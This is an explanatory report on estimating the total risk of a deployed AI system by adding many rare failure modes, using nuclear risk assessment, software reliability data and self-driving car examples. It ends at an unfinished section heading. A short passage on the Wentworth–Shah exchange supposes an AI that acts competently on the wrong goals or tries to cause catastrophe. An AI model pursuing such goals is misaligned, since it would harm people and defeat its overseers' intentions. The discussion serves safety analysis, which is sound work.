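# Adding Up Rare Failure Modes: How to Estimate the Total Risk of Deploying an AI System

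## What is a total deployment risk estimate, and why not drop the small risks?

A total deployment risk estimate is a figure for how often a system will fail and cause harm once people are using it, counting every kind of failure. Engineers have long produced such figures for nuclear power stations and aircraft, but the practice is new for AI systems. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to apply the nuclear and aerospace methods to AI. They criticized current AI assessments for mostly testing a selection of dangers and rarely estimating the total risk.

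An estimate of total deployment risk most easily goes wrong on the small risks. A system can fail in a few common ways and in many rare ones, and each rare one may look too unlikely to include. An assessor who leaves them all out can miss most of the total risk. The statistical idea behind this is old. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* quotes Diaconis and Mosteller's 1989 remark that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen.

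### The basic terms

A failure mode is one distinct way in which a system can fail and cause harm. The term comes from hardware. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a valve, which can fail to open, fail to close, or open when it should not. Analysts give each of these failure modes its own probability. An AI assistant also has different failure modes. For example, it might state a wrong drug dose for a child or send a private file to a stranger.

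Exposure is the amount of use over which failures can occur. The natural unit is miles for cars and flight hours for aircraft. For software, the course notes *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014) list transactions, telephone calls and queries among the suitable units. This report's main example uses conversations. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which matches the definition in IISE's *Z94.16*, an industrial engineering terminology. A rate can cover a single failure mode or all of them together, and the rate for all of them is called the total rate.

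Failure rates depend on what people use the system for. The operational profile describes this use. *Software Reliability Theory*, an encyclopedia article, defines it as the set of operations the software can execute, along with the probability of each. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to determine the profile and use it to guide testing. Suppose one in every 1,000 conversations with an assistant is about children's doses, and the assistant gets the dose wrong in one of every 1,000 of those. The failure rate is one in a million conversations. If hospitals then adopt the assistant and conversations about children's doses become ten times as common, the rate rises to one in 100,000, even though the software hasn't changed.

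Severity is how bad the harm is when a failure happens. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, sorts severity into categories. The top category, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage and losses above $10 million, according to slides from the defence-industry association NDIA.

Screening means leaving a failure mode out of an estimate because its own probability falls below a cut-off. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessments to trace possible accidents and estimate how often each would happen. The NRC glossary describes screening as an integral step in most of these assessments. Without it, the models would become too large to manage.

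### Two formulas

If the failure modes have rates r₁, r₂, and so on up to r_k, then

expected failures = exposure × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k).

This holds even when failures cluster or share a cause, because averages still add. But each incident must belong to only one mode, or the sum counts some incidents twice.

The second formula gives the chance of seeing any failure at all. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

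1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each use has a small probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n uses depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of failures. When n × p is 0.1, the chance is about 10%; at 1 it is 63%, and at 5 it is more than 99%. So a one-in-a-million failure has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 uses and is practically certain to appear in 10 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form, one minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), in which p differs from query to query. They care about this because n varies so widely. Evaluation sets for language models, they note, typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

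This second formula assumes that failures are independent. If they come in bursts, the same expected number of failures falls on fewer days, so a month without any failure is more likely than the formula implies.

### An assistant with 2,005 ways to fail

Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a month and has five common failure modes and 2,000 rare ones. All the figures are invented, and for now every incident counts as equally bad.

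| | Number of modes | Rate of each mode | Incidents a month, each mode | Incidents a month, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5 | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 500 |
| Rare | 2,000 | 1 in 200 million | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,005 | | | 1,500 |

Now suppose the assessor leaves out every failure mode rarer than one in 100 million conversations. This removes all 2,000 rare modes, which together cause two thirds of the incidents. The assessor then reports one incident per 200,000 conversations, when the true rate is about one per 67,000.

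Leaving out any one rare mode doesn't look like a mistake, because each occurs only about once in two months and, by the second formula, has a 39% chance of occurring in a particular month. But there are 2,000 rare modes, so nearly 800 different ones occur in a typical month, most of them just once.

Another problem with the cut-off is that its result depends on how the assessor divides failures into modes, and there is no natural boundary between one mode and the next. If the assessor had grouped the 2,000 rare modes into 20 families of 100, each family would have had a rate of one in 2 million, well above the cut-off. Splitting each common mode into 200 equally likely variants would have put those variants below the cut-off, so they would have been dropped too. The total is 1,500 incidents a month under any of these groupings.

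Philosophers and risk analysts have argued over the same problem under the name *de minimis*, the principle that a small enough risk may be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) describe a dilemma in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. If each locality applies the threshold only to its own residents, each can ignore a risk that is almost sure to kill somebody in the population as a whole. As an illustration, if each of a town's 10,000 residents faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance of at least one death is 1% in that town but 99% across 500 such towns. The alternative is to apply the threshold to everyone's risks combined, including future risks. Real decision-makers can't calculate that total, and having to calculate it would defeat the threshold's purpose of saving them work.

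Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) is a reply to them. A milder defence, acknowledged in the 2020 paper, is that if tiny risks cost far more to remove than large ones, ignoring them may lead to the same choice as a full cost-benefit analysis. That seems right, but it is a reason not to spend money on a risk and gives no reason to leave the risk out of the total.

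Nuclear practice has two safeguards that tie the cut-off to the total. The NRC glossary cites guidance that analysts should set the cut-off so that the total stays stable when they lower the cut-off further. The glossary also quotes an industry standard that counts an accident sequence as significant if it contributes more than 1% of the relevant total by itself, or if it is among the most frequent sequences that together make up 95% of that total.

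In the example, the second safeguard works well. Each rare mode contributes only 0.03% of the total and fails the 1% test, but reaching 95% of the 1,500 incidents requires including all five common modes and 1,850 of the rare ones. The stability check is less reliable, because an assessor could lower the cut-off from one in a million to one in 100 million, find that the total stays at 500, and stop just before the point where it triples. Neither safeguard accounts for a failure mode that nobody has listed.

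### Two meanings of "long tail"

People describe both of the following as a long tail, or a heavy one, and the confusion causes trouble.

One is a tail in frequency, where a very large number of rare kinds of failure, such as the 2,000 rare modes, together make up a large share of all incidents. The other is a tail in severity, where a few failures are so harmful that they account for much of the total harm, however seldom they happen. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* makes both points about self-driving cars, and illustrates the severity tail with the Powerball lottery. Like a Grand Prize, a severe crash is rare and has large consequences, but they are harmful. The odds of a Grand Prize are one in 292 million, so records of a million tickets will almost certainly not include one, though it is what people dream of winning.

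We can include severity in the example by multiplying each mode's rate by the harm of one incident before adding. If one of the 2,000 rare modes does 10,000 times as much harm per incident as an ordinary mode, it still happens only once in two months and is a negligible share of the count. But it adds 5,000 units of harm a month, compared with about 1,500 from all the other modes combined.

With a frequency tail, a company sees a steady stream of incidents, nearly all of them unfamiliar, and fixing any one failure mode barely changes the total risk. With a severity tail, the company's record can look excellent for years. Fixing one mode might remove most of the harm, but nobody knows which one. A probability cut-off is dangerous in both cases because it does not account for the number of modes or their severity.

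### Why assessments organised by scenario miss the frequency tail

Most safety assessments start when someone names a way things could go wrong, and the team then studies that scenario. This suits the severity tail fairly well, because people are reasonably good at imagining catastrophes. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a single-author essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes the engineer's habit of asking for the worst credible outcome. But nobody imagines 2,000 minor ways for an assistant to go wrong, and there would be little benefit in doing so, because the two-thousandth scenario takes about as much work to analyse as the first and accounts for 0.03% of the incidents.

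Wisakanto and colleagues criticise evaluations of AI models for relying on a predetermined and limited set of harm scenarios. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards likewise emphasise risk from specifically identified hazards. Testing doesn't automatically reveal the hazards left out, because, as Koopman (2018) pointed out for self-driving cars, common situations show up in tests and rare ones mostly don't.

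An engineer can use a valve's design to work through the ways it might fail. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this is hard to do for neural networks because nobody can easily break them into smaller mechanical parts with known failure rates. Their inputs are also open-ended, and a failure may require an unusual combination of ordinary inputs.

Even with a long list of risks, a team can underestimate the total if it judges each entry separately. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence that rates each risk individually but doesn't show their sum. The ExxonMobil veteran puts the highest routinely accepted annual risk from a single source, very roughly, at a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. A footnote admits that this ignores the effect of adding risks together. A plant with 1,000 sources at that limit would average one death every ten years, even though each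 source would fall in an acceptable cell of the matrix.

### Two routes to a total

One way to estimate total risk is to list the failure modes, estimate the risk of each, and add them up. Nuclear analysts estimate a frequency for each accident sequence that ends in damage to the reactor core, then sum these into an overall core damage frequency. Wisakanto and colleagues' method follows the same pattern for AI. It rates likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as powers of ten, and aggregates the results in a report card. The list shows which failure modes matter most and therefore what to fix. It can also include events too rare for anyone to have observed, if someone is willing to estimate them. But the total leaves out any failure mode that isn't on the list. Risk analysts call doubt about these omissions completeness uncertainty.

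The other way is to measure the whole system without listing its failure modes. The tester runs it on a sample of realistic use, counts all failures, and states an upper limit on the total failure rate. A typical result, from RIT course slides on software quality, is 95% confidence that the system fails at most 4 times per 100,000 hours of operation.

In the running example, a million conversations drawn from real use would produce about 15 failures. Around five would come from the common modes and ten from the rare ones, probably from ten different modes. A tester who knew none of the 2,005 modes beforehand would still get the total roughly right, as long as they could recognise each failure.

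This second route gives only a count of failures, which offers little guidance on what to repair and holds only for the operational profile in the test. It also needs a lot of exposure to detect low rates. If the total rate had been one in 100 million, the same million conversations would almost certainly have shown no failures.

Where both routes are feasible, each can check the other. If the list adds up to 5 failures per million conversations but the count comes to 15, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, and the assessor should suspect that the list is missing about two thirds of the risk.

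## When do rare failures make up most of the total?

Rare failure modes make up most of the total when there are enough of them to outweigh their low rates. The assistant's rare modes were each 200 times less frequent than the common ones but 400 times as numerous, so they caused twice as many incidents. Had they been only 100 times as numerous, they would have caused half as many incidents as the common modes. An assessor therefore needs to know both how many rare modes there are and how much less frequent they are than the common ones.

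### Two cars with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. In the example, engineers test each car for a billion miles and fix any unsafe surprises they find.

One car has 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. Each kind should occur about ten times during the test, so the engineers will almost certainly see all 100. If their fixes work, hardly any risk remains.

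The other car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each kind turns up once per 100 billion miles. The test produces about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, so the engineers see only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to double that distance.

Before any fixes, the cars fail at the same rate, and the only visible difference is whether surprises repeat. If the engineers fix nothing for the first 100 million miles, each car will have about 100 surprises. In the car with 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 of the 100 surprises will repeat an earlier one, while the car with 100,000 kinds will probably have no repeats.

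Koopman calls the obstacle facing the car with 100,000 kinds the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post from the same year, he warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe if the frequencies of real-world surprises have a heavy tail. He was tentative about whether they do. The slide that describes the real world as heavy-tailed has a question mark in its title, and his 2026 essay still presents the heavy tail as something to expect on open roads. The comparison of the two cars shows how such a tail would affect a test programme, but it is not evidence that real cars have one.

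Self-driving researchers call a related difficulty the curse of rarity. Nearly all driving data contains no safety-critical event, so it holds little information about how to handle one or how often one happens. If failures are independent, estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures. At one failure per million miles, that means 100 million miles of driving, and for a car ten times safer, it means a billion.

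### How quickly the rates fall

Koopman made all the surprises in each car equally frequent, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is unlikely in practice. A more realistic model is a power law, in which the k-th most common failure mode has a rate proportional to k^−a. The tenth most common mode is then a tenth as frequent as the most common one if a is 1, and a hundredth as frequent if a is 2.

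There are ten times as many modes ranked 10,001 to 100,000 as there are ranked 1,001 to 10,000, but each is about 10^a times less frequent. The rarer group therefore causes 10^(1−a) times as many failures as the more common one.

When a is 1, this factor is 1 and each band causes the same number of failures. With a million modes in all, each band causes about 16% of the total, so the three bands beyond the first thousand modes cause about 48%. When a is 1.5, each band causes only about a third as many failures as the one before it, and the modes beyond the first thousand cause about 2% of the total.

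The table gives these shares for four values of a. The last column repeats Koopman's test for a car that has a million kinds of surprise and starts with one surprise per million miles. The test assumes that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it.

| a | Share of all failures from modes beyond the first thousand | Average miles between surprises after a billion test miles |
|---|---|---|
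| 0.5 | 97% | 1.003 million |
| 1 | 48% | 1.6 million |
| 1.5 | 2% | 11 million |
| 2 | 0.06% | 46 million |

When a is above 1, the rates fall fast enough that even infinitely many rare modes add only a limited amount. At a = 1.5, for example, the modes beyond the first thousand would make up at most about 2.4% of the total, however many there were. When a is 1 or below, the share from modes beyond the first thousand keeps growing towards 100% as the list gets longer. At a = 1, it would be 65% with a billion modes instead of a million.

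The benefit of extra testing also varies greatly. At a = 1, a billion test miles raise the distance between surprises to 1.6 million miles, and another nine billion raise it only to about 2.2 million.

Repair also increases the share of failures that come from rare modes. At a = 1.5, the modes beyond the first thousand initially cause 2% of failures. After the billion test miles, they cause about 25% of the failures that remain, because engineers have fixed most of the common modes. A mature system can therefore fail mostly in rare ways even if its tail was light at the start. Its total failure rate will be much lower by then, but an assessor who screens out rare modes will miss a much larger fraction of it.

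Like the effect of a cut-off, the value of a depends on how the assessor divides failures into modes.

### Evidence from software

Ordinary software has the best records for checking these claims. Software engineers call a mistake in a program a fault, and an occasion when the program departs from its required behaviour a failure. A fault corresponds to a failure mode. *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a guide to measuring software quality, points out that a system with many faults may still be very reliable, because the conditions that trigger them may be very rare.

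*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses failures that occurred while a command and control system was being tested. At the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, total test time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown only about 3.6-fold, to 1,054 units. The ratio of test time to mean time to failure had risen from 22 to 70.

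Littlewood and Strigini called this a law of diminishing returns. Faults with high failure rates tend to cause failures first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that the table covered one program and relied on one statistical model, but said they had consistently seen the same pattern in their own work.

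Diminishing returns from testing are weaker evidence of a heavy tail than they may seem. In Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, going from 80 million to nearly a billion test miles would leave the failure rate almost unchanged. In the command and control system, a similar increase in testing cut the failure rate by nearly three quarters. Its mean time to failure grew roughly as the square root of test time, as it would under a power law with a = 2. This rough fit to a single program can't rule out a large group of faults too rare to have affected the test, but it puts the system well on the light-tailed side of the line.

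How bad can the remaining faults be? Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a worst case. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate λ and programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives a period of use t is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t. A much more frequent fault would almost certainly have shown itself already, and a much rarer one contributes little by itself. The maximum is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so a program that began with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

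N / (e × t).

This assumes that usage stays the same and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with an experiment on programs containing 31 known faults, and most observed times to failure were better than the limit. Under the formula, a ratio of 70 for Littlewood and Strigini's system requires at least 190 faults at the start, 60 more than the first 130 failures could have exposed.

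The limit helps only if N is known and fairly small. For Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the limit after the billion-mile test is one surprise every 27,000 miles, which is far worse than the car's starting rate. Bishop and Bloomfield noted that if a program had infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would not change its failure rate. Programmers can estimate the number of faults in conventional software from its length, but nobody has a comparable way to count the failure modes of a neural network.

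#### The IBM data

The most detailed figures come from Edward Adams, who traced the failure reports for nine major IBM software products and published his analysis in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduced his results. Averaged across the nine products, they were:

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
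|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The years are years of use, so a fault in the top row can still cause frequent failures across a large customer base. With 250,000 machines running the program continuously, it would cause a failure somewhere about once a week.

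A third of the faults are in that top row, yet they cause less than 1% of the failures. With each row up the table, a fault causes failures about 3.2 times less often, but the number of faults is never more than 2.5 times as large, so each row adds less to the total than the one below it. The nine products had very similar distributions, so the averages don't hide a product with a heavy tail.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from removing relatively few high-rate defects, which users find early in a product's life. For most defects found later, he thought a typical customer would do better to wait until one caused trouble than to install every fix in advance. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams also found that most failures came from faults that programmers had introduced while trying to fix something else.

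Others at IBM used the data to criticise judging software by its number of faults. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, observed that a company could remove more than 60% of the errors but reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. Cobb and Mills recommended choosing tests at random according to the operational profile, since such tests find the frequent failures first. They calculated that this would improve the mean time to failure 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the program. This advantage depends on some faults causing failures more often than others, whereas the faults in each of Koopman's cars all have equal rates.

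Some writers have mistaken Adams's third of the faults for a third of the failures. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, wrote that testing could be expected to find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures, and asked what to do about the remaining third. By Adams's figures, the faults he had in mind cause 0.8% of failures. The mistake is easy to make, and Cobb and Mills's own table labels the shares of faults as "percent failures". The middle column must show shares of faults, because dividing each share by the time between failures and scaling the results to total 100% gives the last column.

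Ladkin's concern about very rare faults still holds after the correction because he was writing about safety-critical systems, where a fault may cause a trivial share of failures and still be unacceptable. The strictest standard he discusses allows one dangerous failure per billion hours, a rate too low for testing to demonstrate in practice. A fault from the top row causes a failure about once every 5,000 years, or 44 million hours. If those failures were dangerous, that one fault would exceed the limit more than twentyfold.

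The IBM data cover only reported faults, and there may have been many more that were too rare to appear. To double the total failure rate, though, faults that each cause a failure once in 50,000 years would have to outnumber all the recorded faults by more than 400 to one. That seems implausible for a conventional program, but more plausible for a system that has to handle everything that can happen on a road or in a conversation.

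### Can engineers fix a long tail one failure at a time?

Ordinary things can combine in an enormous number of ways, and some combinations change what a system ought to do. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. A car trained on many examples of pedestrians, poles and stop signs may still get this wrong.

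John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle failures of this kind. He imagined a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact in a new way and cause a failure. He put the number of possible problems at 100⁶, or a trillion. If 30% of the car's failures were like this, he wrote, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them individually and barely reduce their number.

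The trillion is too high because it counts each group of six subsystems once for every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far more than anyone could fix one by one. A commenter on the post raised a better objection, pointing out that having many possible failures doesn't make them likely. In the power-law model, a billion possible failures could cause nearly all of a car's accidents or almost none. Wentworth's conclusion depends on his assumption that they cause 30%. If that is right, engineers can still remove the other 70%, and then progress will nearly stop.

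Wentworth also illustrated severity with a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. About once a year it faces claims of around $5 million, about once a decade $25 million, and in general N million dollars every N^1.5 months. After each big fire the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire, and eventually it has eliminated 95% of them. Wentworth argued that its expected loss would still be infinite, because the largest fires had yet to happen.

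His figures don't give that result, because claims 100 times as large arrive 1,000 times less often. The very large claims therefore add little to the average, which comes to no more than about $3 million a month. For the expected loss to be infinite, claims 100 times as large would have to be no more than 100 times rarer. Severity follows the same rule as frequency, so the tail dominates only if harm grows at least as fast as the rates fall. Another commenter noted that an insurer can't lose more than the value of what it insures in any case. Wentworth had said at the outset that he was more confident in his conclusion than in any particular model. In the comments he added that long-tail problems mostly come from many unrelated rare events with limited consequences, though extinction risks are an exception.

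#### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted much of this but disagreed about what it implied. He pointed out that large technology companies build extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing problems as they appear. Wentworth agreed, but replied that such software doesn't need to be highly reliable. He wrote that if even one in a hundred bugs at Google, Facebook or Microsoft killed somebody, lawsuits would have put those companies out of business years ago.

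Shah's main point was that usefulness often depends on getting the failure rate below a threshold. For example, he suggested that a product might win 1% of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1%, half of it at 0.01%, and 99% at 0.001%. In that case, engineers only have to get the total failure rate low enough, without eliminating every rare failure. Whether they can get there by fixing problems one at a time varies from field to field.

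The power-law car example partly supports Shah's view. Suppose a car is acceptable once it averages 10 million miles between surprises. A billion test miles are enough at a = 1.5, but about two trillion are needed at a = 1. Fixing failures as they appear can therefore be practical for one system and impractical for another, even when both have the same initial failure rate and target.

Shah also doubted that the argument applied to the worst outcomes. He thought it very hard for an AI system to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake or random exploration. He reasoned that the system would have to be trying to cause one, and that to succeed it would have to generalise very well to new situations, so it should also handle rare situations well.

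Shah himself raised the main counterargument, that a system might generalise well in its abilities but badly in its motivation, and so act competently on the wrong goals in unfamiliar circumstances. Wentworth thought this was roughly the right objection. In his view, even a system with unlimited data and computing power, able to predict the world as well as possible, would need someone to specify correctly what people want, and he expected that specification to go wrong in a long tail of unusual cases. Shah agreed that this was a strong reason to work on AI safety, but did not think it showed that things would probably go badly.

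Shah conceded that AI systems were quite likely to make dumb mistakes, and that these could plausibly be bad enough to kill people. This concession matters more to an estimate of total risk than the rest of the exchange. His argument excludes such mistakes from the estimate of existential risk, but they still count as ordinary failures.

#### Fixes that cover more than one failure

Koopman's and Wentworth's pessimism depends on each fix removing only one kind of failure. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's car belong to 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. A billion test miles would then expose about 63% of the families, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. With families of 1,000, the car would be as easy to fix as the one with 100 kinds of surprise. The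 number of kinds of failure each fix removes therefore matters as much as the number of failures the testers see.

In his 2018 post, Koopman recommended using observed road data to infer whole classes of unusual situations. He also wanted cars to detect when a situation is new, so that they can stay safe without a fix specific to it. Wentworth similarly pointed to methods that don't require waiting for failures to occur, such as stress tests and formal proofs that software meets its specification.

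Machine learning models may not generalise from the examples they are trained on. Koopman warned in 2026 that retraining a car on a situation it got wrong may not even correct that one error, and he cited a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He wrote that companies had by then spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there were too many edge cases to catch them all. He thought they only needed to catch enough that people would accept the remaining risk, but that this was easily a decade away, if it was possible at all.

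Robotaxi companies use remote assistants, people who help when a car cannot determine what to do. An assistant can deal with situations that engineers have not listed and that have not come up in testing. But the car first has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant then needs time to understand what is happening. Koopman regards the first step as a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations for which they have little training.

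## How are known failure modes added together?

Safeguards such as remote assistants complicate adding up the risks. A car that misreads a situation causes harm only if the assistant also fails to step in, whereas many other failures cause harm by themselves. Engineers handle both cases with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method used to estimate core damage frequencies at nuclear plants.

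### From initiating event to total

Analysts begin with initiating events, which the NRC describes as disturbances to normal operation that could end in an accident if nothing stops them. In a nuclear plant, the cause may be internal, such as an equipment failure or a fire, or external, such as an earthquake. Analysts estimate how often each event happens, then work out what could follow.

Suppose the initiating event is a wrong dose for a child, which the assistant gives in one of every million conversations, or 100 times a month. Hospitals have put two safeguards between the assistant and the patient. A checking program compares each dose with a drug database and misses one wrong dose in ten. A nurse then reviews the dose and misses one error in 20. An event tree starts from the wrong dose and splits at each safeguard into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Multiplying the frequency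 of the wrong dose by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path.

| What happens to the wrong dose | Calculation | Times a month |
|---|---|---|
| The program catches it | 100 × 0.9 | 90 |
| The program misses it and the nurse catches it | 100 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Both miss it | 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.5 |

Only the last path harms a child. The safeguards cut the rate of harm from one in a million conversations to one in 200 million, and that is the rate for one of the assistant's rare failure modes.

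Analysts often get figures like the program's one-in-ten miss rate from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. Suppose the program misses a wrong dose when its entry for the drug is out of date (6% of the time), when it runs out of time (3%), or when the patient's record lacks both weight and age. Each is missing 10% of the time, so if the gaps are independent, both are missing 1% of the time.

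A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is enough to produce the failure, but only if every cause in it is present. This tree has three minimal cut sets: the outdated entry, the time-out, and the missing weight together with the missing age. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results, which gives 6% + 3% + 1% = 10%.

Analysts do this for every initiating event and add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in harm. They repeat this for different operating states, because a reactor still carries some risk when it is shut down. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes a full-scope assessment as one that combines the risks from all these contributors.

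#### Drawing the trees correctly

Mistakes in the structure of a fault tree can make the total wrong even if the probabilities are right. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells analysts to trace causes one step at a time. If a component sends no signal, it may have received none, or it may have received one and failed to pass it on. An analyst who considers only the missing input leaves out the chance that the component itself failed. The handbook also has a "No Miracles Rule", which forbids analysts to assume that a component will happen to fail in a way that stops an accident.

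If the same failure appears under two names, the software treats it as two failures. Below an OR gate, it counts the failure twice. Below an AND gate, the error is more dangerous because the software treats a single failure as an unlikely coincidence of two.

NASA also advises against modelling failures in too much detail. A valve has over 100 parts, but data on individual parts are scarce or don't exist, so modelling each one mostly adds uncertainty. NASA recommends dividing failures only as finely as the data and the purpose of the analysis allow, but finely enough to reveal anything that several components depend on. This gives analysts a practical way to separate failure modes, which have no natural boundaries.

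Many engineers also keep a table, called a failure modes and effects analysis, that records, for each component, what happens if it fails. NASA warns against combining these tables into a fault tree. They don't show how the causes relate to one another, and they aren't guaranteed to cover all the causes. The same warning applies to a list of AI risks in which each entry has its own rating.

Once the events in a fault tree have probabilities, analysts can calculate how much each one contributes to the total. In many past fault trees, according to NASA, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the total probability. Similarly, in Adams's IBM data, the most frequent 20% of faults caused about 93% of failures. In the assistant, the most frequent 20% of modes cause only 47% of incidents. NASA's figure covers only events that engineers put into a tree, so it can't rule out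 a large group of rare failures that nobody listed.

AI assessments seldom get as far as adding failure modes together. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain how analysts could adapt event trees and fault trees to AI. They find that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure a model's capabilities. In their view, a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it measures neither the likelihood nor the amount of harm.

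### Why a plain sum is close enough

The 10% for the checking program is slightly too high. Occasionally the drug entry is out of date and the program also runs out of time, and the sum counts that miss twice. If the causes are independent, the exact figure is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99), or 9.7%.

A sum of probabilities is never lower than the chance that at least one of the events happens, and for rare events it is only a little higher. If the events are independent and their probabilities add up to S, the sum is too high by at most S²/2. A sum of 10% is too high by at most half a percentage point, and a sum of one in 10 million is too high by at most one 20-millionth of its value.

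The shortcut fails when the probabilities are larger. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a page from a software manual, warns that the sum can exceed 1. Adding over a small unit of exposure, such as one conversation, avoids this problem. The assistant's 2,005 failure modes add up to 0.000015 per conversation, so overlaps hardly matter. Over a month they add up to 1,500, which is a correct expected number of incidents but can't be a probability.

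### Limiting the sum of what is left out

Nuclear analysts survey a long list of hazards and screen out those that would add little risk. *Screening of Other External Hazards*, by Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse (2026), describes this screening for hazards from outside the plant. At older plants, analysts can drop an external hazard if it would damage the core less than once in a million years. That threshold is 1% of the highest total rate of core damage, once in 10,000 years, at which plants can still choose to use risk estimates in regulatory applications.

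The same cut-off would be far too loose for newer reactors. Westinghouse's AP1000 has an estimated core damage frequency of 2.2 per million years from all hazards together, so a hazard just below the old cut-off could raise that total by almost half. NRC guidance therefore sets the cut-off relative to the plant's baseline risk, which lowers the cut-off to about once in 100 million years for newer designs.

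Screening items one at a time against a cut-off can leave out much of the total risk. For example, Fiely and colleagues divided meteorites into 17 classes by diameter and estimated, with deliberately cautious assumptions, how often each class would devastate a given site. Only meteorites 25 to 50 metres across exceeded the new cut-off of 1 per 100 million years, at about 3.1. An analyst who screened each class separately would drop the other 16, even though they add up to about 3.5 per 100 million years. That is more than half of the meteorite risk and three and a half times the cut-off.

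Fiely and colleagues avoided this mistake by adding the classes before applying the cut-off. They give a total of 6.15 per 100 million years, although their figures for the 17 classes add up to about 6.6. Both totals are above the cut-off, so meteorites need further analysis.

They offer this as an example of wasted effort, because a safer plant's analysts have more work to do even though meteorites strike it no more often than an older plant. Their proposals include basing the cut-off on the risk from all hazards, which would roughly double the AP1000's cut-off, and ignoring impacts so destructive that the reactor accident would hardly matter by comparison. Their complaint about the effort is reasonable, since meteorites account for only about 3% of the AP1000's estimated risk, but an analyst has to add up the classes to find that out.

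A sound screening rule therefore limits the combined rate of all the dropped failure modes as well as the rate of each one. For example, the assessor can rank the modes by rate and drop them from the bottom until the dropped ones reach 5% of the total. The 95% test in the NRC glossary works this way, so the assessor could drop only 150 of the assistant's rare modes under it.

Multiplying the number of dropped modes by the cut-off gives an upper limit on their total rate, even if nobody has estimated their individual rates. This limit doesn't cover failures missing from the list, which the NRC treats separately as completeness uncertainty.

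### How aviation divides a total in advance

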